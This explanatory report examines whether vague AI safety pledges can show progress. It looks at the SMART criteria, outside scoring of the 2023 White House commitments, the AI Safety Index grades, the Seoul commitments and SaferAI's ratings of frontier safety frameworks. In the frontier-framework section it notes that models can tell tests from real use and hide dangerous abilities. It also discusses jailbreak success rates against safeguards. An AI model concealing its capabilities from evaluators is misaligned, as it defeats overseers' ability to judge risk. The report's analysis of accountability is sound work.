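# Whether AI Safety Commitments Without Measurable, Dated Objectives Can Show Progress

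## What it takes for a commitment to show progress

An AI safety commitment is a public statement by an organisation that it will do something, or achieve some outcome, to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. Companies that develop AI make such commitments to governments, as several did at the White House in 2023, and publish longer ones as policies on their websites. Governments make them in national strategies. Most of the companies' commitments are voluntary. Outsiders see little of what happens inside a company, so what they can later find out about a commitment depends heavily on its wording. Many commitments include neither a measure nor a deadline, and a sceptic may conclude that such commitments cannot show progress at all. Taking a vague pledge and making it more specific one step at a time helps to assess that conclusion.

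Suppose an AI developer announces, "We will strengthen our security." A commitment's *objective* is the state it aims at, and the objective here is so loose that almost any activity would count towards it, including installing a new spam filter for the press office.

The first fix is to name what the commitment covers. The company now promises to strengthen the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. An outsider can now rule out some security work, such as work on the spam filter, as progress on the commitment.

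Next the company publishes a description of how it guarded the weights on 1 January. This is a *baseline*, the recorded starting point for judging later change. Readers who get an updated description a year later can tell whether anything is different, though perhaps not whether it is better. To make that clear, the company has to pick an *indicator*, an observable quantity or fact that serves as evidence about the objective. It picks the number of staff accounts that can copy the weights without a second person's approval, which was 400 on 1 January. Readers can now tell that a change to 390 is an improvement and a change to 410 is not. An objective is *measurable* if some indicator can show how close the company is to meeting it.

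With a target value of 20 accounts, 390 no longer passes for success. But without a deadline the company still cannot fail, because five years later, with 390 accounts, it can say it is on its way. A date of 31 December rules out that answer and makes the objective *time-bound*. The date also lets an outsider judge pace. Management guidance from UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, calls for a starting point, an end point and some points in between at which people can evaluate progress. A count of 385 in June would strongly suggest that the company will miss its target. If a public miss would harm the company enough to make its departments coordinate to avoid one, the goal is a *forcing function*.

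The pledge still needs a source of evidence and a judge. The company names the records of the system that grants access as the source, so that the count doesn't rely on a press release. It also appoints someone to read those records and settle unclear cases, such as whether an account that a backup program uses is a "staff account". The pledge now reads: "By 31 December we will cut the number of staff accounts that can copy our model weights without a second person's approval from 400 to 20 or fewer, and an outside auditor will count them from our access records and publish the result."

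### Kept promises, advancing work and falling danger

That pledge is much better, but it is still about accounts, whereas the worry behind it was theft. People who discuss safety commitments often merge three claims: that the organisation kept its promise (*compliance*), that the work advanced towards the objective (*progress*), and that the danger fell (*outcome*). Small variations on the story show that each can be true while the other two are false.

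Suppose the company had promised only to commission an outside test of its defences every year. This is a *process commitment*, a promise to carry out an activity whatever its result. If the testers find forty vulnerabilities and nobody reads their report, the company has kept its promise, but it has done nothing to fix the vulnerabilities and the weights are as easy to steal as before.

Suppose a company promised to cut its staff accounts to 20 by 31 December but only got down to 60. It broke its promise, though it made a lot of progress toward the target. Meanwhile, thieves found a route through a supplier instead of staff accounts, so the danger did not fall.

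In the remaining case, the company does nothing and the count stays at 400, but the police arrest the only gang skilled enough to steal the weights. The danger falls, but the company deserves no credit for it.

Auditors make a similar distinction. In a *compliance audit*, an independent auditor checks whether an organisation did what its rules or policy say, for example by counting the accounts. In a *performance audit*, an independent auditor checks whether a programme is set up to achieve its aims and is achieving them. A performance auditor would have to ask whether having fewer accounts makes theft harder.

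Evaluators of health programmes use a finer scale. *General concepts of goals and goal-setting in health* (Ogbeiwi, 2021) describes five levels: input (money, staff, materials), process (the work done), output (its immediate result), outcome (a specific, measurable result within about a year) and impact (a broad effect after five years or more). This report uses "outcome" for a fall in the danger itself, which is closer to what Ogbeiwi calls impact. AI companies can easily report headcounts, budgets and completed tests, but these belong to the lower levels and do not by themselves show the impact the public cares about. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by independent experts, described real advances in training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but added that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

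### The SMART criteria

George T. Doran introduced the SMART checklist for writing objectives in a two-page article in *Management Review* in November 1981. Doran was a consultant and, according to Haughey in *A Brief History of SMART Goals*, a former director of corporate planning at the Washington Water Power Company. In his original version, which differs slightly from the one most people now know, an objective should be specific (aimed at one area for improvement), measurable ("quantify or at least suggest an indicator of progress"), assignable (it is clear who will do it), realistic given the available resources, and time-related, according to the extracts in RapidBI's *Why SMART Objectives don’t work*. RapidBI's *Introduction to SMART objectives and SMART Goals* finds most of these criteria in a 1965 paper by Anthony Raia, who already wanted goals tied to a completion date.

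Ogbeiwi reports Doran's complaint that most American companies set formal goals ineffectively or not at all. Doran was writing for corporate officers, managers and supervisors who had to set objectives for a company, a department or a section, so the person checking a SMART objective would be a colleague or a boss with access to the books. This may be why the SMART criteria don't include a source of evidence or an independent judge, which an outsider reading a public pledge needs most. They don't explicitly include a baseline either. Bjerke and Renger (2017), in *Being smart about writing SMART objectives*, point out that nobody can apply all the criteria at once without baseline data. For example, it is hard to call a cut to 20 accounts realistic without knowing whether there are 40 today or 4,000.

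Doran was also less strict about the SMART criteria than his followers. *The (over)use of SMART goals for physical activity promotion* (Swann, Jackman, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in his original text, he did not expect every objective to meet all five criteria and thought that in some situations "it is not realistic to attempt quantification". He warned that managers who insisted on a number could lose the benefit of a more abstract objective, and he held that the objective and its action plan mattered together. So a critic who faults an AI company's pledge as not SMART because it lacks a number is applying a stricter test than Doran's.

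Doran's criteria are weak as a theory of motivation. Swann and colleagues note that Doran cited no theory or evidence, and they report a meta-analysis of exercise programmes in which specific goals raised activity about as much as vague ones did (effect sizes of 0.59 and 0.51, with no significant difference). But specific goals do let other people verify whether they were met. Someone who resolves to "be more active" may walk just as far as someone who resolves to walk 10,000 steps a day, though a stranger with a step counter could tell only whether the second person had kept the resolution.

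Another of their examples is more worrying for anyone who wants numbers in safety pledges. Health insurers in China offered cheaper premiums to customers who reached daily step targets, and a market appeared for electronic cradles that rock a smartphone until its step counter reaches the target, without anyone walking. A company with a quota of 20 accounts could similarly have forty people share one login.

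### The sceptical argument

The case against unmeasured, undated commitments can now be put in premises:

1. Progress is change from a baseline towards a goal.
2. To show such change to an outsider, someone needs an indicator.
3. To judge whether the change is fast enough, someone needs a date.
4. A commitment without measurable, dated objectives supplies neither an indicator nor a date.
5. So a commitment without measurable, dated objectives cannot show progress.

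Progress is, almost by definition, movement from a baseline, but this description fits some commitments badly. If a company promises never to release a certain kind of model without safeguards and all goes well, there is no change to observe. An outsider can ask whether the company kept its promise, and perhaps what the outcome was, but there may be no progress to find.

A bigger problem is that the argument treats two conclusions as one. If an indicator is missing, nobody can show progress at all. If only the date is missing, an outsider who watches the count fall from 400 to 200 has certainly seen progress but cannot say whether it came soon enough. An undated pledge has no point at which it fails, which is a serious defect in accountability, but the sceptic can conclude that progress cannot be shown only when the indicator is missing.

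Three further points are open, and only actual cases can settle them.

Doran asked only that an objective suggest an indicator of progress, which need not be a number. A test is a *decidable criterion* if two informed observers with the same evidence would answer it alike, with or without numbers. One example is whether a company has published a named policy on its website. If such tests are good enough, the "measurable" requirement in the sceptic's argument is easier to meet than it seems. However, a yes-or-no test shows only whether an objective has been met, not progress towards it, unless somebody breaks the objective into several such tests.

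The absence of an indicator from a commitment does not prove that nobody can show progress on it. An outsider could write a scoring sheet for a company's vague promise, as researchers did with the White House pledges. The company may object that it never agreed to be judged on those terms, and sometimes the objection will be fair.

A commitment can be tied to an event instead of a date. Developers often make an *if-then commitment*, a promise that if a model reaches a given capability, certain safeguards will be in place. This promise has no calendar date, but it can still fail, because a model may reach the capability before the safeguards are ready. Since nobody knows when a capability will appear, tying the safeguards to the capability could even be more sensible than tying them to a year. But this works only if people can tell when a model has reached the capability.

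One could also accept the sceptic's conclusion but deny that it matters. Ogbeiwi describes Whitehead's distinction between action-oriented targets, which have an indicator and a time frame, and symbolic targets, which are broad, unmeasurable and meant to stir people to act. A vague safety pledge may be symbolic in this sense, and may do some good inside the company that makes it. But then the company should not later cite the pledge as evidence of progress.

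### Frontier safety frameworks and the trouble with thresholds

Most if-then commitments appear in *frontier safety frameworks*, which are developers' published policies for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from their most capable models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for releasing models and some form of accountability. Eight set conditions under which they would halt development. Nine used *capability thresholds*, which are descriptions of a level of model ability meant to trigger stronger safeguards. For example, the Abu Dhabi company G42 lists as one of its thresholds a model that enables a person with only introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological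 weapon.

Most of these thresholds are qualitative. Microsoft defends this approach as more flexible while the science is young, and METR names only xAI and Magic as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The European Union, by contrast, asks signatories of its code of practice for general-purpose AI to use measurable risk tiers.

A number would not remove the difficulty, because the risk of catastrophe cannot be observed directly. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats a safety framework as a measurement model, which estimates that risk from things people can observe, such as test scores. Social scientists judge such a model by its validity (whether it captures what it is supposed to capture) and its reliability (whether different evaluators using it would reach the same answer). The paper studied the first version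 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, but the doubts about validity apply widely. Developers rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and the result depends on how expert and inventive the testers are. Real attackers may be better at this and have more time. They may also combine several models that each fall below the threshold, or build software around one model that makes it more capable than it was when tested. It has also recently become common for models to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can stay hidden during the evaluation.

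The most important error for an if-then commitment is what Kasirzadeh calls a false negative, where the developer places a model in too low a risk class. The condition for stronger safeguards then appears unmet, so they are never triggered. A compliance auditor who accepted the classification would find that the developer had kept its commitment.

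## The 2023 White House commitments, scored by outsiders

The first major safety commitments that leading AI companies made to a government are a good test of the sceptic's argument because they contain almost no measures and no deadlines. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to them, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

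The text of the July commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and independent experts;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
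5. help users tell whether AI made a picture, video or recording;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what people should use them for;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies said that they were making these commitments immediately and intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. They set no deadlines in between. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a weaker model without red-teaming it and still keep its commitments.

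Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. The sixth commitment required them to publish reports about their models, but they did not have to tell the public how they were carrying out the other seven.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The White House did not include a scoring scheme with the commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote one in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, with two to seven for each commitment, and took the wording of every indicator from the commitments' text. They then scored each of the 16 companies on all 30 indicators, making 480 judgements. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company scored 1 on an indicator if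 its documents were enough to show that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they were not.

The researchers preferred yes-or-no scores to a scale for three reasons. They wanted to break the commitments into separate pieces that a scorer could decide one at a time. Narrow questions also leave less room for subjective judgement. Finally, scoring is simpler when the only line to draw is between 0 and 1. The researchers admit that this method loses information, since a company that does barely enough gets the same point as one that does far more.

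Two of the researchers scored every pair separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but about half of the final scores are ones, and two people assigning ones at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The criteria were not yet decidable where the two scorers disagreed. Some of the disagreements may have come from early drafts of the criteria, which the team refined as it went along, but Wang and colleagues also blame the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

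The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of 30 points), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Every indicator has the same weight, so the seven on public reporting count for more than three times as much as the two on rewards for reporting weaknesses. If each commitment counts equally instead, the average drops to 49%.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but the researchers gave full marks by default to the half that make no models producing either. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

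Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's headline average for the 16 companies is 17%, with 11 at zero, including Palantir. Its detailed tables instead give Palantir full marks by default because, as far as the researchers know, it does not develop frontier models. That change alone raises the average to 23% and reduces the number of companies at zero to 10. Neither score for Palantir is based on evidence about its security practices.

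Outside scorers can also require more than the companies promised. Under the fourth commitment, companies could either set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in their AI systems, or add those systems to an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate point. Google extended its existing programme to cover generative AI and got 50%, though on a plain reading it had done everything this commitment required. The sixteen companies averaged 34%. If either option were enough, eight of them would pass and the average would be 50%.

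### What counts as empowering a team

Wang and colleagues consider the seventh commitment the clearest case of vagueness. In it, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" (the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products), advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and working proactively to manage AI's risks. The researchers turned each of the first four items into one indicator, but the fifth and broadest has no indicator of its own.

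The first of the four is whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. In the main text, the researchers required a company to name such a team explicitly and its documents to indicate that the team had adequate resources "and/or" the authority to address risks. The appendix requires both sufficient resources and authority, so a well-funded team with no power would pass under the main text's wording but fail under the appendix's.

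Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's trust and safety team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before products launch, and Inflection's safety team has the authority to block malicious users. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee but got a zero because the researchers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. Microsoft also got a zero, despite having a responsible AI council. Salesforce failed too, although it had paid for staff to study trust and responsible AI, which seems to count as resources.

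Only half of this indicator can be checked objectively. Anyone can check whether a company names a trust and safety team, although the result depends a lot on the label, since Inflection passed with a "safety team" and OpenAI failed with a safety committee. It is harder to say how much money is adequate for such a team. Google's documents show that its team reviews products before launch, but that doesn't establish whether the team has ever stopped a launch, and two careful readers could disagree about whether reviewing without stopping anything counts as power.

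Someone could write a better question, such as whether the team can delay a launch without an executive's approval. Two observers with access to the company's rules would probably give the same answer. But the companies didn't sign a commitment to that. Wang and colleagues stayed close to the original wording, which keeps companies from accusing them of inventing obligations but also preserves some of the original vagueness.

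The vagueness also makes it hard to apply a consistent standard. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of such abuse. They had decided to credit helpful steps even where a company also did something contradictory. They were much stricter about helping citizens understand AI, an indicator under the eighth commitment that no company passed. OpenAI got no point for the $2 million AI education fund it had launched with Microsoft, because the fund was meant to explain what AI can do but not its nature, limitations and impact as well.

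### Undisclosed or undone

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero in their study can mean either that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. They also note that the companies promised to publish their evidence only under the sixth commitment. IBM, for example, sells security services that would help clients protect sensitive systems, but it scored zero on all three indicators for model weights because it does not clearly say that it uses those services on its own Granite models. It probably uses some of them, but the public record doesn't show whether it does.

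A company can also have good reason to say little about its security, since a detailed account of how it guards its model weights would help a thief. The researchers reply that for every indicator on model weights, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably say more without harming themselves. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that the companies that published less have poor security.

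A score of one has its own weakness because it relies on the company's word. The researchers consider it fair that companies control their scores by deciding what to publish. But this means a company could raise its score by writing better web pages, without changing how it builds or guards its models.

Even if every score is correct, a high score cannot show that the pledge changed anything, because the study has no baseline. The companies may well have been keeping their promises, but some of the evidence describes what they were doing before they made the pledge. Meta earned two of its 20 points with documents from 2022, one on a climate partnership and one on a course in deep learning. The source for Salesforce's point on protecting children dates from 2019.

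All 16 companies passed the indicator on reporting what their models can do, which a company that wants customers would do anyway. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups of signatories had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the scores mostly reflect how the companies differed when they signed.

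Their three recommendations follow from these difficulties. A commitment should be precise, stating a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show completion. It should be targeted at a particular company or kind of company, since it makes little sense to ask firms that mostly don't develop models to guard model weights. It should also let the public verify what happened, for instance through a report from each company six months after signing. They particularly want these reports to explain what companies did differently because of the commitment.

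The researchers ask for a criterion that can be judged met or unmet and a dated report, neither of which requires a numerical target. Publishing a report would not be enough by itself, because several companies had already published accounts of how they met the commitments, and the researchers did not always accept them. Meta, for example, counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that goes beyond public disclosure. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it took, but add that such a page doesn't prove the actions were enough.

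### Grading the same companies again

If someone repeated the study with the same 30 criteria, the 2024 scores would become a baseline that the companies never supplied. Outsiders have already tried repeated scoring on a broader set of questions. SaferAI, a nonprofit, scores companies' safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card that began in November 2024. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it openly hopes the grades will put reputational pressure on companies.

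For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public sources and an optional company survey. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven experts then graded the companies in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts judged how good the companies' safety practices were, whereas Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their promises.

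In the first edition, Anthropic got a C, the best grade of six companies. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) got D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The two most recent editions compare as follows.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
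|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four companies' grades fell, Meta's rose and three stayed the same, which looks like a trend. None of the companies had set a target for its own grade, so if the trend is real, outsiders can observe change that a company never promised to measure.

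OpenAI's score of 2.28 is two hundredths of a point short of a C+, which starts at 2.3 on the American grade scale that the index uses. xAI's score is now 0.65, well below the 1.0 needed for a D. If the December edition used the same boundaries, OpenAI's drop in grade could reflect a tiny change in score, while xAI's must reflect a larger one.

Changes in the rubric are more damaging. The experts are supposed to apply absolute standards, but each decides how to weight the evidence, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a grade fell because the company got worse or because the experts changed their priorities. In July 2026, for instance, the experts flagged military use of AI as an emerging risk under current harms and criticised Anthropic for its military work. Including this was reasonable, since companies' military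 work had changed since 2024, but a current-harms grade that counts military work isn't comparable with one that gives it little or no weight.

The list of companies also grew, from six in 2024 to eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. This affects the rankings often quoted in news reports more than it affects the grades. Between 2024 and 2026, a company's rank could fall simply because better companies had joined the list. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI had slipped from fourth to seventh. That drop is informative because the newcomer, Mistral, came last and did not push any other company down.

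An overall grade is an average, so it can stay the same while a company improves in some areas and gets worse in others. Anthropic got a C+ both times. In the latest edition, the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and it urges Anthropic to reverse that change. It also credits all four companies, and xAI, with publishing fuller safety frameworks.

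The retreat from the pause promises is the index's best evidence of a trend, and it doesn't depend on the grades. Anyone can check whether a promise is still there by comparing a company's new policy with the old one, which serves as the baseline. This comparison only shows changes in what companies promise, and a company that drops a promise it would never have kept has not become more dangerous by doing so.

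The results for existential safety, which is about preventing catastrophic loss of control over very advanced AI, are harder to interpret. In December 2025 every company got a D or an F, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025). In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 table, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The accompanying text says that no company exceeds C-, which is true but suggests better grades than those in the table. Little seems to have changed in seven months, but the companies set no date for reaching a C, so outsiders have to decide for themselves how much improvement to expect in that time.

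The institute could make its comparisons more reliable without help from the companies. It could use the same core yes-or-no indicators in every edition and publish the answers separately from the grades. It could also ask each new panel to grade one old evidence file along with the new ones. If the July 2026 experts had given OpenAI's December 2025 file a C, readers would know that the grading standard had changed, rather than OpenAI's practices.

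## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks they produced

The White House commitments had no deadline. Ten months later, on 21 May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to one in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the summit they hosted in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the original text. Each company undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Outsiders can easily check whether a company met that deadline, but the text is much less specific about what the framework should contain.

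In eight paragraphs, each company committed to assess the risks of its most capable models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds. "In the extreme", it committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. It also committed to assign people and resources to this work and tell the public how the work was being carried out. The drafters repeated the eight White House commitments in very similar words, again without measures.

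The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. For example, companies must assess a model before deploying it, but they need to assess it before and during training only "as appropriate". They may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, and in practice the company makes that judgment.

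One sentence in the closing notes is more demanding: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But it does not specify who should be able to assess this, so a company could argue that its own staff are enough. The British government's science department had asked for slightly more in guidance quoted in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025). It wanted thresholds to rest on "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

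### Who met the deadline

On 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, the UK government added four signatories to the official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the four as NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from when xAI had published only a draft, sorts the twenty signatories as follows.

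| What the company had published | Original sixteen | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
| A draft framework | xAI | |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax, NVIDIA |

Three of the nine original signatories in the top row had already met the commitment to publish a framework before they signed it. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The other six appear to have published theirs by the Paris summit.

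Drawing up this table did not require thirty indicators. The borderline cases concern whether a document counts as a framework, not when it was published. xAI published its policy, but by calling it a draft, it did not clearly commit to following it. IBM summarised its existing practices for governing AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

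The deadline also shows how late the other companies were. xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025, and METR later added NVIDIA to its list. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had a framework and six had published nothing similar. It may be unfair to expect a company that signed on 7 February to finish a framework by the 10th, but signing late doesn't excuse a ten-month delay.

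The deadline may have pushed some companies to act, since a draft in the month of the summit is what one would expect from a company hurrying to avoid a public miss. It clearly did not work for Mistral, a French company that missed the deadline even though the summit was in Paris. The commitments include no penalty for lateness, and only the companies that signed them can be faulted for missing the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba also have no framework, but they never promised one.

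On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, announced that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component" of the commitments. The wording presumably means that each had missed at least one component, since Meta had published a framework that month or earlier. Reaching this verdict requires someone to read the documents and judge whether they fulfil the commitments.

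Some of the Seoul commitments can be checked against the frameworks fairly mechanically. The Seoul text requires thresholds, and by METR's December 2025 count the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds. These companies may still comply, because the text lets signatories define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. The promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous leaves less room for interpretation. METR found that Cohere's published framework has no conditions for halting either development or deployment, which may be the most important part of a framework.

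### The governments' own deadline

On the last day in Seoul, 27 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China, signed a ministerial statement with the European Union. According to the law firm Freshfields, they set "the ambition to develop shared risk thresholds" for frontier AI and aimed to have proposals ready before the summit in France. Shared thresholds would have helped outsiders a great deal, because each company currently decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

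No shared thresholds appear to have resulted. Shortly before the Paris summit, Pistillo still found no harmonised approach across the industry. At the end of the year, each framework METR compared had its own thresholds or none.

Like the companies, the governments had a date, but it is much harder to say who missed it, because they had announced an ambition to work on something together and no single government had to produce a document. METR can put Mistral on a list of companies without a framework, but an equivalent list of governments would have to include all of the signatories or none. A deadline makes lateness visible only if somebody in particular has to deliver something by then, a condition that Doran's SMART criteria covered under "assignable".

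### Scoring the twelve frameworks

A company can publish its framework on time and still commit itself to very little. SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores these frameworks, examined the contents of the twelve in a study first published in December 2025 and later revised. It used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework never mentions and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard, with five possible scores in between. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

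| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | Composite of best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, G42 third with 24%, and Cohere last with 8%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

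For the last column, the researchers took the best score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each of the 65 criteria and combined these scores using the same weights. This hypothetical framework scores 54%, three times the median. A company could reach that score by copying what its competitors have already written, so the low scores are not only due to an impossible standard.

It is less certain that a company could also carry out what other companies have written. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) has the best score. The leaders may have something to learn from smaller companies, or, as SaferAI also suggests, a company without very dangerous models may find it easy to make ambitious promises about them.

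### A risk tolerance and a pair of indicators

The criteria for analysing and evaluating risks have the lowest maximum score, and they matter most to an outsider who wants to know whether a company has kept its commitments. They rely on three terms. A *risk tolerance* is the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a test of what a model can do. A *key control indicator* is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. If a risk indicator passes its threshold, the paired control indicator has to reach a set level before the company goes ahead.

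Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model helps someone carry out a deadly biological attack. Its risk indicator is the share of amateurs who can complete a harmless laboratory exercise with the model's help, and the threshold is 20%. The company's analysts estimate that releasing a model above this threshold without safeguards would create a 2% chance per year of such an attack. To bring this down to 0.1%, the safeguards have to stop 19 out of 20 would-be attackers. So the control indicator is the share of expert testers posing as attackers who fail to get useful help, and its required level is 95%.

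Now suppose 25% of amateurs complete the exercise with the company's new model, and 80% of the expert testers fail to get past its safeguards. The first result triggers the requirement and the second doesn't meet it, so the company can't release the model yet. Anyone with both results would reach the same conclusion.

It is easy to choose a bad control indicator. SaferAI's example of a measurable one is a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Because this indicator counts attempts instead of people, it can be weaker than stopping 95% of attackers, even though it sounds stricter. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

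The weakest part of the example is the estimate of 2%. Nobody can observe how often such attacks would happen, and a company that put the figure at 0.1% would need no safeguards. But if the company publishes its estimate, biologists and security experts can at least call the figure absurd.

None of the twelve companies has published a complete chain of this kind. None expresses its risk tolerance as a combination of the severity and probability of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Eight of the twelve score 10% or less on quantitative thresholds for risk indicators, and phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are typical. OpenAI does have a numerical threshold for models that speed up AI research. It is a leap like that from o1 to o3 in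 a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Control indicators are scarcer, and no company scores above 10% on quantitative ones for a deployed model's safeguards. Google DeepMind scores higher on protecting model weights from theft, because it ties its capability thresholds to an existing scale of security levels from RAND, a research organisation. Companies can borrow such scales from ordinary cybersecurity, but the need to measure a chatbot's safeguards is recent.

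A threshold and a planned response to crossing it are not much use without each other. The Future of Life Institute noted in December 2025 that xAI had quantitative thresholds but had not specified how breaching one would lead to any mitigation. An outsider could establish that a model had crossed a threshold without knowing what xAI had to do about it. The fuller frameworks that xAI and the four other leading developers have published since then sometimes still lack quantitative thresholds and clear authority to make decisions, according to the institute's July 2026 index.

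### Discretionary wording

A company that says it "may" do something complies whether or not it acts, so an auditor could never find a breach. SaferAI therefore scores such wording lower than "will", and it found many examples. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if risks are "material and unjustifiable", and Google DeepMind's arguments for why a model is safe "may be updated if deemed necessary".

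Companies also keep discretion by giving their executives the final say. OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Naming the decision-maker is better than leaving it unclear, but if a company sets no limit on the risk its leadership can accept, an outsider can check only that the right people made the decision.

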